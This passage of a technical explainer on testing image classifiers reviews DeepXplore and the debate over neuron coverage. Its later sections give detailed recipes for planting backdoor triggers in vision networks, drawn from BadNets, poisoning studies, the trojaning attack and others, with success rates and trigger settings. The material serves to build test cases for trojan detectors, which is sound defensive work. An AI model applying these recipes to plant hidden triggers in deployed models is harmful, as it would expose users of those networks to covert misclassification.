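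In another experiment, the tool helped to find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30 per cent of the nines in MNIST as ones and trained one LeNet-5 on the result and another on the original data. They then generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the polluted network as 1, and looked up the training pictures most similar to them. This recovered 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled digits. The figure does not account for correctly labelled digits that the lookup also returned. The method requires a second network trained on clean data. Anyone who has a clean copy of the same data can compare the labels directly, so the experiment is mostly of interest where the clean network comes from a different source.

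### What a disagreement proves

Software engineers call this approach differential testing. They use it on programs such as compilers, where two implementations should give the same result for the same input, so a difference points to a bug in at least one. Similarly, if two classifiers give different labels to a picture that has one correct label, at least one classifier is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

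Pei and colleagues label the images for retraining by majority vote, so with three networks, the label is the one that two of them agree on. This vote is weaker evidence than a vote among independent networks, because the objective includes the other networks' scores for c, and the search therefore selects images that they still classify as c. The majority label will nearly always be the seed's original class, so using it amounts to assuming that the change has preserved the label. That assumption is reasonable for a moderate change in brightness, but when a rectangle hides part of a digit, the network that changed its prediction may be the correct one.

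This method can't detect an error that all the networks share. If they all classify a darkened stop sign as a speed limit sign, the tool doesn't report it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, because most developers build and train their networks independently. The likelihood depends on how often the networks make the same errors. Suppose each of three networks fails on 10 per cent of darkened images. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.1 per cent. If they always fail on the same images with the same wrong answer, all three fail together on 10 per cent, and the method detects none of these errors.

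The failures are unlikely to be fully independent. In these experiments, the three networks for each kind of data learned from the same collection, and if that collection lacks night scenes, all three have the same gap. The objective also gives little or no reward to an image that lowers every network's score for c, so the search steers away from lighting conditions that make all the networks fail.

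The networks also have to differ enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues compared a LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies of itself and allowed 1,000 steps per search. When the training sets differed by one picture, the tool found no disagreements. It needed 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 pictures, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. Adding one filter (a small group of shared weights) to each layer brought the average down to 70 steps. A company that compares last month's network with this month's retrained version should expect slow searches, and finding no disagreement would not mean that either version is sound.

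A tester with a labelled test set can avoid most of these problems. Every image in the permitted set keeps the seed's label by definition, so the search needs only one network and only has to lower that network's score for the correct class. An error counts even if other networks share it, and the tester doesn't need a majority vote to decide which label is correct. Comparing networks is still useful where labelling is expensive, for example with thousands of hours of unlabelled road video.

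### Neuron coverage and its critics

The λ2 term comes from an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line that never runs. For neural networks this measure is useless. Ten random pictures were enough to execute all the code of every network that Pei and colleagues tested, since the same few lines of arithmetic process every image. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

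coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test image) / (number of all neurons)

The formula in their paper has "for all" test images, whereas the one given here has "for at least one". Taken literally, their formula would count only the neurons that every image activates. Their explanation and experiments use the version given here, and anyone who programs the measure should do the same.

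As support, the DeepXplore paper reports that two digits of the same class shared an average of 74 active neurons out of 268, compared with 46 for two digits of different classes. Images that activate new neurons thus tend to be images of a new kind. The paper also reports that DeepXplore's images covered about 34 per cent more neurons than the same number of random test images.

The search was run on 2,000 MNIST seeds, three times with the coverage term (λ2 = 1) and three times without it (λ2 = 0), to see whether coverage improves the search.

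| Run | Neuron coverage, without and with the term | Average L1 distance from the seed | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

With the term, the search found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this acceptable because the L1 distance, their measure of diversity, rose by 7 to 30 per cent. But they measure the distance between each altered image and its own seed, not between the altered images. Under the lighting filter, a larger distance means a larger change in brightness. The experiment therefore shows that the term made the search alter images more before the networks disagreed, which is weak evidence for a greater variety of errors.

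Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two norm-bounded attacks, Carlini–Wagner and PGD (projected gradient descent, a multi-step version of FGSM), and added a term that rewards evenly spread neuron outputs, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using eight networks and many settings, and calculated how coverage correlates with three properties a tester might want.

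| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look, by two automatic scores | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

The average attack success rate fell from 65 per cent without the added term to 35 per cent with the term at its highest weight. In one example with digits, raising coverage by about 40 per cent made the network classify 45 per cent of the images as "8", because eights already activate many neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the published code of DeepXplore and found that many of its road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original labels. These images are invalid tests, because nobody can read a steering angle from a white picture, and a limit on brightness would have excluded them.

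The correlations suggest that coverage is mostly unrelated to finding errors, a milder conclusion than the abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. More than half of the correlations between coverage and attack success are weak, and the averages over networks lie between −0.38 and 0.10. Some loss of attack success was also to be expected, because any second goal takes effort away from the first. Both attacks limit the L-infinity distance, so the study does not directly test coverage as a guide for producing dirt or occlusion images.

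Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. For unaltered images, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured an average coverage of 86 per cent at t = 0 and 1.2 per cent at t = 0.75, so a coverage figure cannot be interpreted without its threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100 per cent coverage. It also notes that further errors turn up after coverage is complete, so even full coverage is no reason to stop testing.

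Other researchers came to similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage more likely come from the part of the search that looks for errors, which in DeepXplore would be the terms without λ2. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, and networks retrained on its images did not improve as coverage rose.

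Most later work has tried to replace the measure. *RobOT* ranks test images by the network's loss, on the grounds that images with a high loss help most in retraining. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts only the neurons that contribute most to changes in the loss under small disturbances. It reports finding about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier tools.

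NLC, a measure from 2023, drops the threshold and records how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding images to a test set can lower its NLC score. If two images give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any image that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4 per cent below the highest.

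Kim and colleagues still partly defend coverage by distinguishing it from the ability to find faults. They argue that a set made up only of hard cases may find many faults while covering little of what the network does. A low correlation with attack success therefore doesn't show that coverage fails at its purpose, which is to reveal neglected areas. They recommend judging coverage measures by real or deliberately planted faults, and note that there is no good benchmark of real ones yet. This defence gives a tester no reason to set λ2 above zero when the aim is to find errors.

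Research on coverage-guided testing continues nonetheless. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies published up to April 2025. They list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing among the open challenges, so the assumption behind DeepXplore's λ2 term was still unproven eight years after that paper.

### Grids, sliding rectangles and random dirt

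Many of these changes don't need a gradient. Pei and colleagues report that VGG-16 took about 0.12 seconds to compute one prediction and its gradient on a 2017 graphics card. A prediction alone takes less time, and current hardware is faster, so the times below are generous upper limits for one 224 × 224 pixel image.

| Change | Versions to try | Time at 0.12 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, up to 40 of the 255 steps either way | 80 | 10 seconds |
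| Lighting, all possible shifts | 510 | 1 minute |
| Black 50 × 50 square, every tenth row and column | 324 | 39 seconds |
| Black 50 × 50 square, every position | 30,625 | 1 hour |
| Ten equally dark specks of 5 × 5 pixels | About 10⁴⁰ | Out of reach |

For lighting, the grid is the better method. If the network answers correctly at all 80 levels, the tester has proved that it withstands this lighting range on this image. A gradient search that finds no error doesn't prove this, because it follows only the local slope. If the network's confidence falls slightly as the picture darkens, the search keeps darkening it and may miss an error 30 steps in the other direction. DeepXplore's published counts for images all concern lighting. Pei and colleagues compared the tool with random test pictures and norm-bounded adversarial images, but not with a brightness grid, so their results don't show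 that the gradient was needed.

A sliding rectangle works the same way as long as its contents are fixed. The tester moves a plain black or grey block across the picture and records the model's answer at each position. Trying only every tenth row and column can miss a narrow weak spot. A sensible compromise is to start with coarse steps, then try every position near where the correct class's score fell most.

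The gradient is worth using when the attacker chooses what the rectangle contains, because a grid search cannot try every possible filling. A black square did not fool the linear classifier discussed earlier, but a gradient finds a harmful filling in one step because it shows whether to raise or lower every pixel value at once.

Placing dirt at random estimates how often it causes an error, while gradient search looks for an arrangement that causes one. If 300 random arrangements cause no errors, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all arrangements would. That may be enough for someone worried about ordinary mud, but not for someone who expects an attacker to choose the arrangement.

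A tester can use the gradient of the correct class's score to find bad arrangements of specks. A speck of 5 × 5 pixels has 48,400 possible positions, and trying them one at a time would take about an hour and a half at 0.12 seconds each. Darkening a patch by d lowers the score by roughly d times the sum of the gradient inside it, so a single gradient gives an estimate for every position. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and real specks are dark. The tester should therefore run the network on the few hundred positions with the largest estimated drops, keep the one that lowers the score most, and recompute the gradient before placing the next speck. Testing the same number of random arrangements for comparison shows whether the gradient helps on the network in question.

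Computing a gradient also requires the network's weights. Someone testing a network through a vendor's online service, or inside a complete camera whose software compresses the picture first, may see only the final output. Grids and random placement also work in these cases.

DeepTest, a tool for self-driving networks that Tian and colleagues published in 2018, covers a wider range of changes. It applies image transformations to real road pictures, including affine ones, which shift, turn, stretch or slant the picture. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest's method as a greedy search for higher neuron coverage, keeping whatever raises coverage and building on it.

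DeepTest replaces the second network with metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output may change when the input changes in a known way. For example, the steering angle should stay nearly the same when the scene gets darker. This test needs no labels, but a network that makes the same steering error in both images still passes. The rule also has to suit the transformation, because turning or shifting a road scene can change the correct steering angle.

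Given what later studies found about coverage, a tester can use DeepTest's transformations without its search. Trying each transformation at fixed levels, and then in pairs, takes little time. Ten brightness levels combined with ten rotation angles make 100 versions of a picture, which take 12 seconds to produce at the speed given above. Six settings with ten levels each make a million versions, and a search guided by the network's loss becomes the better choice.

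## Configuring a trigger and planting it in a test network

A tester can darken, block or dirty the pictures given to any finished network, but a trigger only works on a network that somebody has altered to respond to it. To test whether an inspection tool detects trojans, a tester therefore has to make trojaned networks or get them from someone else.

Planting a trigger in a test network lets the tester check a detection tool's result against a known answer. The tester knows the target class and every pixel of the pattern, and so can see whether the tool found the real trigger or only raised an alarm. If the tool finds nothing in a network of unknown origin, the tester can't tell whether the network has no trigger or the tool missed it. The tester also needs networks of the same design without a trigger, to count false alarms.

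In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a contest called TrojAI, which supplies more than 10,000 trojaned networks without disclosing the attacks behind them. This secrecy stops contestants from tuning a detector to a known trigger, but it also makes it hard to learn which property of a trigger caused a detector to fail. *TrojanZoo*, by contrast, is a software collection of eight attacks and 14 defences that lets users set the trigger themselves.

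### Reporting two measures together

Attack success rate means little without clean accuracy. A digit classifier that labels every image "3" has a success rate of 100 per cent for the target "3" but a clean accuracy of about 10 per cent. An untouched network has high clean accuracy and a success rate near zero.

That last figure depends on which pictures the tester stamps. If the test set includes pictures that already belong to the target class, an attack with no effect still scores 10 per cent when there are ten equally common classes. This seems to have happened in the tests of Pang and colleagues, where one failed attack scored 10.3 per cent on ten classes and 1.0 per cent on a hundred. If the tester leaves out the target class, a failed attack scores close to zero.

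The tester should also run the stamped pictures through a network without a trojan, since a sticker can cause errors just by hiding part of the image or adding a distracting feature. In one experiment with traffic signs, a yellow square cut such a network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent through occlusion.

To compare attacks fairly, Pang and colleagues limited the training of each trojaned network so that it lost less than 3 percentage points of clean accuracy, then compared success rates. They also varied the share of stamped pictures in the training data to see how clean accuracy and success rate changed together. For every attack they plotted, a small loss of clean accuracy came with a disproportionately large gain in success rate. A single pair of clean accuracy and success rate is therefore one point on a steep curve, and a slightly different training run could have produced a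 very different success rate.

### Planting through the training data

The simplest way to plant a trigger is to add pictures stamped with it, and falsely labelled, to the training set. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a customer who sends a network's design to an outside company for training and checks the finished network on a private set of ordinary pictures. The dishonest trainer stamps the trigger on copies of a random share of the training pictures, gives the copies the labels the attack calls for, and trains the network on the originals and the copies together.

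The network learns to recognise the trigger during training, and nobody has to design that part of it. A stamped 7 labelled "8" differs from an ordinary 7 only in the stamp, so the network can fit both labels only by learning to detect the stamp.

For digits, Gu and colleagues used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner is always dark in MNIST, so that no ordinary digit could set off the trojan. In one version of the attack, they labelled stamped images of one digit as another digit, and they tried all 90 pairs with the single pixel. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for the honestly trained network, and the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of stamped images.

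A harder version of the attack raised every stamped digit's label by one, so that a stamped 0 was classified as "1" and a stamped 1 as "2". The network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. It still gave the attacker's label to more than 99 per cent of stamped digits, and its error on unstamped digits was 0.48 per cent, against 0.50 per cent for a network trained only on clean data. Adding more stamped digits to the training set made the attack more reliable but raised the error on unstamped ones. The attack still worked when stamped digits made up only 10 per cent of the training set.

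The traffic-sign experiments used a detector that finds signs in a street scene and then sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The training set had 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of a sign. The sticker was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. They scaled it with the sign but couldn't tilt it to match, because the data did not record the sign's angle. They wanted the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

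| Network | Stop signs correct | Speed limits correct | Warning signs correct | Average | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three networks would pass a validation test, which is fair if the customer checks only average accuracy. The damage is easier to see by class. Accuracy fell by 3.6 to 12 points on ordinary speed-limit signs, the class that received the falsely labelled stop signs. Reporting clean accuracy for each class therefore shows more reliably how well the trojan is hidden.

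The researchers also found trigger-specific responses in different layers for the two tasks. Both digit networks had filters in the first layer that responded only to the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign networks, probably because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when a sticker was present.

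### Faint patterns and a few dozen pictures

A trainer who controls the whole training process can poison a tenth of the data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, such as one member of a data-collection team, who can add a few pictures but doesn't know the network's design or the rest of the training set. The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and an attack counted as a success only if the network named the target person with a score above 0.85.

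The blended trigger covers the whole picture, using the stamp formula given earlier with the mask set to the same value, α, at every pixel. The pattern was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random coloured noise. People overlook the noise at higher values of α than the cartoon because the noise has no recognisable shape.

The value of α can differ between training and use. A faint pattern suits the poisoned training pictures because people inspecting the data are less likely to notice it. Chen and colleagues found that the attack succeeds more often as α rises at test time, so the attacker can use a stronger pattern there. In one experiment, they blended purple sunglasses into the training faces at α = 0.2, where the glasses are hard to see, and used them at full strength in the test. With 57 poisoned pictures in the training data, the model misclassified more than 90 per cent of the test pictures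 as the target person.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Share of about 600,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-picture blend | 115 | 0.02% | Above 80% |
| Sunglasses, opaque or at α = 0.2 in training | 57 | 0.01% | Above 90% |

Even fewer pictures, only five, were enough when the trigger was one particular photograph with random noise of up to 5 of the 255 steps. Such a trojan lets in only the face in that photograph, whereas the sunglasses work on any face.

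These tiny percentages understate how often the network trains on poisoned pictures. All 57 carry the target person's label, and the training procedure draws 90 pictures per person in every epoch, however many that person has. For a target with the average of about 470 pictures, the poisoned ones make up roughly 11 per cent of the pool, or about ten of the 90 drawn in each epoch. A poisoning rate is easier to interpret if the tester states it for the target class as well as for the whole set.

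Chen and colleagues also report a third measure, the success rate when someone uses the wrong pattern. It should be zero. If any pair of glasses sets off the trojan, the network has learned to respond to glasses in general, and an inspector is likely to find the trigger by accident.

### Planting in a finished network

The attack by Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier with the face-recognition network VGG-Face, starts from a published network without its training pictures and has five steps:

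1. Choose a mask, such as a square in one corner or the outline of a logo.
2. Select a neuron in a middle layer that the masked pixels can influence. For each candidate, add up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the layer before, and take the neuron with the largest sum.
3. Compute the pattern. Fill the mask with random colours, and follow the gradient to bring the neuron's output as close as possible to a high target value, leaving everything outside the mask at zero.
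4. Reconstruct a training picture for every class. Start from an average of many faces and adjust its pixels until the network gives that class a score near 1.
5. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron. Each reconstructed picture appears twice, once plain with its own label and once stamped with the attacker's label.

Step 3 minimises (v − f(x))², where f(x) is the neuron's output for the stamped input x and v is the target value. With several neurons, the algorithm sums one such term for each. The output doesn't have to reach the target. In one illustration, v was 100, but raising the output from 0.1 to 10 was enough. Retraining then strengthens the path from this neuron to the attacker's class and weakens other connections into that class, so that the model doesn't also assign ordinary faces to it.

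The choice of neuron affects both the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy on clean images. In VGG-Face, the output of the neuron picked by the selection rule rose from 0 to 107 under its computed pattern, while a randomly chosen neuron in the same layer stayed at 0 whatever the pattern. With the selected neuron, the attack succeeded on 91.6 per cent of stamped pictures of people the network was trained to recognise, and clean accuracy was 71.7 per cent. With the random neuron, these figures were 47.4 and 57.3 per cent.

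The reconstructed pictures usually look nothing like the people they represent. Gradient descent alone leaves sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and retraining might teach the network to rely on them. Liu and colleagues therefore smooth each picture by penalising these differences, which raised clean accuracy from 69.7 to 71.4 per cent in their example.

#### Three simpler designs that failed

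An attacker might prefer a familiar logo to a computed pattern. Liu and colleagues tried this by finding neurons that respond to a given logo and strengthening their links to the output. The resulting network classified 65 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time. They explain that an arbitrary logo activates many neurons slightly but none strongly. To change the network's answer with these small effects, the attacker has to enlarge many weights, which also changes the answers for ordinary faces.

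The yellow square in *BadNets* was also arbitrary, and it worked, probably because Gu and colleagues had real training data and could train a detector for it into the network. Retraining only the later layers on reconstructed pictures can't create new features in the early layers, so the trigger has to suit the features already there.

The attacker can also skip the inner neuron and compute a pattern that directly raises the target class's score. With the same mask size and transparency, this succeeded on 18.7 per cent of images of people the network was trained to recognise and 39.7 per cent of images of other people, while the inner-neuron method succeeded on 100 per cent of both. Clean accuracy was 78.0 per cent with either method. In an untampered network, the pixels under a small mask have little influence on the final score, so there may be no pattern that raises it enough. There are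 also no later layers to retrain, so the attacker can't strengthen the connection between the pattern and the target class.

Ordinary incremental learning, which adds new examples to a network while changing its weights as little as possible, failed for a related reason. Liu and colleagues trained VGG-Face further on stamped pictures from another public collection. The network then gave the attacker's answer for 99 per cent of stamped pictures from that collection, but for only 36 per cent of stamped pictures of the people it was originally trained to recognise, because its old associations with their faces outweighed the small weight changes.

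#### Results over several tasks

On average, the attack added 2.35 per cent to the test error and succeeded on 96.58 per cent of stamped original data and 97.15 per cent of stamped data from other collections. These averages include a speech recogniser and a network that classifies the tone of a sentence. For face recognition, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and succeeded on 95.5 per cent of stamped originals. For a network that estimates age from a photograph, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and always succeeded.

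A fifth network steered a car in a simulator and output a number between −1 and 1 for the wheel angle, so a success rate doesn't apply. The trigger was a billboard beside the road, and retraining made the network steer slightly right when the billboard was in view. The squared steering error stayed at 0.018 on the normal road and rose to 0.393 with the billboard. In the demonstration, the small errors accumulated until the car left the track. A tester who trojans a controller should run whole drives, because the error on single frames doesn't show where the vehicle ends up.

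The attack can run on a laptop, but it can take days. For VGG-Face, computing the trigger took 13 minutes, retraining took 218 minutes, and reconstructing a picture for every person took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, although the paper says the whole attack can be done within a day. A tester who has the original training data can skip the reconstruction.

### Shape, size, transparency, position and neurons

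Liu and colleagues varied the settings of the VGG-Face trigger one at a time. The unaltered network classified about 78 per cent of the original pictures correctly.

| Setting varied | Value | Clean accuracy | Success on people the network knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| | Apple logo | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| | Watermark | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| Size, as a share of the picture | 4% | 55.2% | 71.5% |
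| | 7% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| | 10% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| Transparency | 0% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| | 30% | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| | 50% | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| | 70% | 71.8% | 36.2% |
| Neurons excited | 1 | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| | 2 | 71.5% | 81.3% |
| | All in the layer | 62.2% | 53.4% |

Success on strangers was 100 per cent in every row except the half-transparent one (98.7 per cent) and the 70 per cent transparent one (91.0 per cent). The network makes no strong prediction for a face it never learned, so the trigger changes the output easily. Testing only on strangers would have missed almost all of the differences in the table.

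**Shape.** The watermark was a line of text spread over the whole picture. Some layers of VGG-Face use max pooling, which divides the input into small regions and passes on only the largest value in each. According to Liu and colleagues, this step discards the thinly spread watermark more often than a compact stamp. Because it also does comparatively little harm to clean accuracy, a watermark suits a test in which the trigger should sometimes fail.

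**Size.** A larger stamp improved both measures, while the 4 per cent stamp lowered clean accuracy by almost 23 points. Liu and colleagues explain that a large stamp makes stamped and ordinary pictures easier to tell apart. The attacker therefore has to choose between a large trigger that people notice and a small one that makes the network's accuracy look suspicious.

This trade-off is smaller in other attacks. The single bright pixel in *BadNets* had almost no drawback, and Pang and colleagues report success rates above 95 per cent with one-pixel triggers. When they enlarged a trigger from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 pictures, the success of most attacks rose by less than 10 per cent. A small stamp probably has a much larger drawback in VGG-Face because that attack plants it without the training data.

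Making the stamp more transparent left clean accuracy unchanged but reduced the attack's success rate from 98.8 to 36.2 per cent. Pang and colleagues found the same effect across several attacks, with success falling sharply once transparency passed 60 per cent. For a trigger that is hard to see but still works, a small opaque stamp is usually better than a large faint one, unless the attack optimises the faint pattern.

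**Position.** Liu and colleagues published no table on position. A trigger is easiest for the network to learn when it is always in the same place, as in Gu and colleagues' attack, which put it in the corner of the digit images. Pang and colleagues tested a version of Chen and colleagues' attack that puts the trigger in a random place in each training picture, so that the attacker can later place it anywhere. With a 3 × 3 stamp at 80 per cent transparency on CIFAR-10, this version succeeded on 11.5 per cent of pictures, which is close to no effect, while a fixed BadNets trigger succeeded on 72.4 per cent. With an opaque stamp on larger pictures, the rates were closer, at 82.8 per cent for the random position and 90.0 per cent for the fixed one. An attacker can therefore vary the position with little loss of success if the stamp is strong.

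Exciting every neuron in the layer reduced both measures, because the stamp barely affects some of those neurons. The best results came from neurons in the middle of the network. A neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small part of the picture, and so from only part of the stamp, while choosing a neuron close to the output leaves few layers to retrain.

The rows of this table aren't all comparable with each other, because the researchers apparently varied size using opaque stamps but shape using stamps with 30 per cent transparency. The results for the 7 per cent stamp are identical to those for zero transparency, and the results for the square match those for 30 per cent transparency.

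This also helps explain an inconsistency in the paper's main result, which lists the face trigger as "7% * 70%" and calls the second number transparency. The main result gives a success rate of 95.5 per cent, but the table gives 36.2 per cent at 70 per cent transparency. The main result exactly matches the row for the Apple logo, which belongs to the slightly faded series. The "70%" therefore probably means opacity, in which case the mask value inside that stamp was 0.7, not the 0.3 implied by the paper's wording.

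### Triggers that survive retraining

Many users download a network and retrain part of it for their own task. A trojan may survive this because people often keep the early layers and replace only the last few.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining by adapting their backdoored network for American signs to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. They retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean pictures and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The trigger sticker lowered the resulting network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent. The same sticker lowered accuracy only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent in a Swedish network derived from an American one without the backdoor.

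The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average drop in accuracy of 25 per cent for a strengthened version of the attack. Before releasing the American network, the attacker multiplies the input weights of the neurons that respond to the sticker by a factor k. At k = 20, the Swedish network classified 45.1 per cent of stamped signs correctly, about 25 points fewer than the honestly trained network did with the same sticker, and its accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3 per cent. At k = 100, the two figures were 30.8 and 59.4 per cent, and a user with any honestly trained network for comparison would probably notice the lower clean accuracy. After retraining, the attack makes the network wrong more often but no longer determines which wrong answer it gives.

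Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained the last two layers of their trojaned age network to recognise gender. The trigger reduced the retrained network's accuracy from 76.2 to 56.0 per cent, but reduced that of a network without a trojan only from 76.7 to 74.8 per cent.

Retraining the whole network weakens the attack much more than retraining only the final classifier. In the tests of Pang and colleagues, retraining only the final classifier left the BadNets trigger with a success rate of 72.3 per cent and the pattern computed by Liu and colleagues' method with 89.6 per cent. Retraining every layer reduced these rates to 30.4 and 27.1 per cent. The Latent Backdoor attack, which was designed for this situation, still succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time after every layer was retrained. It trains the network to give stamped pictures the same inner representation as the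 target class, and doesn't depend on the final layer. A tester whose users retrain every layer should include an attack of this kind, or the test will be too easy.

A trojaned network may even appear more accurate than the original. Liu and colleagues included a public data set when they retrained the object classifier VGG16, then measured accuracy on that same data set. The trojaned network scored 2.7 points higher than the original, and the trigger worked in 99 per cent of cases. As they point out, the gain is due to overfitting, but someone choosing a network from an online ranking would not see that.

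### Triggers that are not small stamps

Mislabeled poisoned pictures are easy to find by checking the labels. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) leave all labels correct. They add a faint pattern to some training pictures of the target class only, then to pictures of other classes at test time.

For digits the pattern is a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, where j is the column, m is the number of columns and Δ is the strength. The picture gets steadily brighter from left to right. With Δ = 30 on the 0-to-255 scale, no pixel changes by more than 30 steps, an L-infinity distance of 0.12, and the dark background hides the slope from a casual viewer. Traffic signs have too much texture for a network to pick out such a ramp, so there the pattern is a wave of vertical stripes:

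v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

With Δ = 20, f = 6 and pictures 32 pixels wide, the brightness rises and falls six times across the sign, by at most 20 steps either way.

Keeping the labels correct makes the trojan harder to plant. When a picture is falsely labelled, the network has to learn the trigger, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label. But the network can learn to label a 3 with a ramp as "3" from its shape alone, so it may ignore the ramp. Barni and colleagues therefore had to alter much more of the target class, and success fell rapidly when they altered less than 20 per cent of it. If they altered too much, they risked producing a network that needs the ramp to recognise the class at all.

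The success rate also depended on the target class. With 20 per cent of that class altered and the same strength in training and testing, it ranged from 23 per cent for the target "4" to 77 per cent for "2". With 40 per cent altered and a test strength of 80, the success rate was at least 90 per cent for all four digits in the paper's table, and clean accuracy stayed above 97 per cent. For MNIST, 20 per cent of one class is about 1,200 pictures, or 2 per cent of the training set.

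The method was less convincing on traffic signs. The stripes often had to be much stronger at test time than in training, and Barni and colleagues average the success rates in their table over only the seven of 16 classes that were easiest to attack. These rates aren't comparable with averages over all classes.

Reflections are another trigger that spreads over a picture. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020, a different team from the one behind the Trojan attack) imitates the ghost image that appears when a camera photographs something through glass. Pang and colleagues describe the calculation as convolving a second photograph with a kernel, which means replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, for example to blur it, and then adding the result to the original picture. *Reflection Backdoor* reports high success rates on five data sets and three computer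 vision tasks. Someone checking the training data may mistake such pictures for ordinary bad photographs, but is more likely to be suspicious of a coloured square in the same corner of many pictures.

A colour filter computes each pixel's new colour from its old one, for example by multiplying every blue value by 0.6. A blue value of 200 falls by 80 and a value of 50 falls by 20, so the amount of change depends on the picture. Unlike a stamp, the filter has no shape, position or size in pixels, so the tester configures it by recording the rule and its strength.

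In some attacks the pattern depends on the picture. An earlier draft of *TrojanZoo* includes one called Dynamic Backdoor, in which a second network generates the pattern and its position. The attacker trains this generator together with the trojaned network. The tester has to keep the generator as part of the test material, because one saved stamped picture would not be enough to reproduce the attack on another picture.

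### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

Published attacks differ in the size, transparency and position of the trigger, and in the pictures and network used. Pang and colleagues ran eight attacks under shared settings, with ten trojaned networks per setting and 100 pairs of clean and stamped pictures per network. The ranking of the attacks changed with the settings. The table gives success rates for CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet.

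| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3 × 3, 80% transparent | ImageNet, 3 × 3, opaque | ImageNet, 7 × 7, 80% transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| Computed pattern (Liu and colleagues' Trojan attack) | 91.5% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Reflection | 52.1% | 94.6% | 11.2% |
| Randomly placed trigger | 11.5% | 82.8% | 11.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| Extra module added to the network | 10.3% | 100.0% | – |
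| Trojan trained to hide in the inner layers | 74.3% | 82.6% | 12.0% |
| Pattern and network optimised together | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

The extra module ranks last in the first column and first in the second. It overwrites the network's output only when it detects the exact trigger, so it works perfectly on an opaque stamp and fails on a faded one. All eight attacks work well in the second column, but in the third, where the trigger is a faint square of seven by seven pixels, the only one that works is the attack that optimises the pattern and the weights together.

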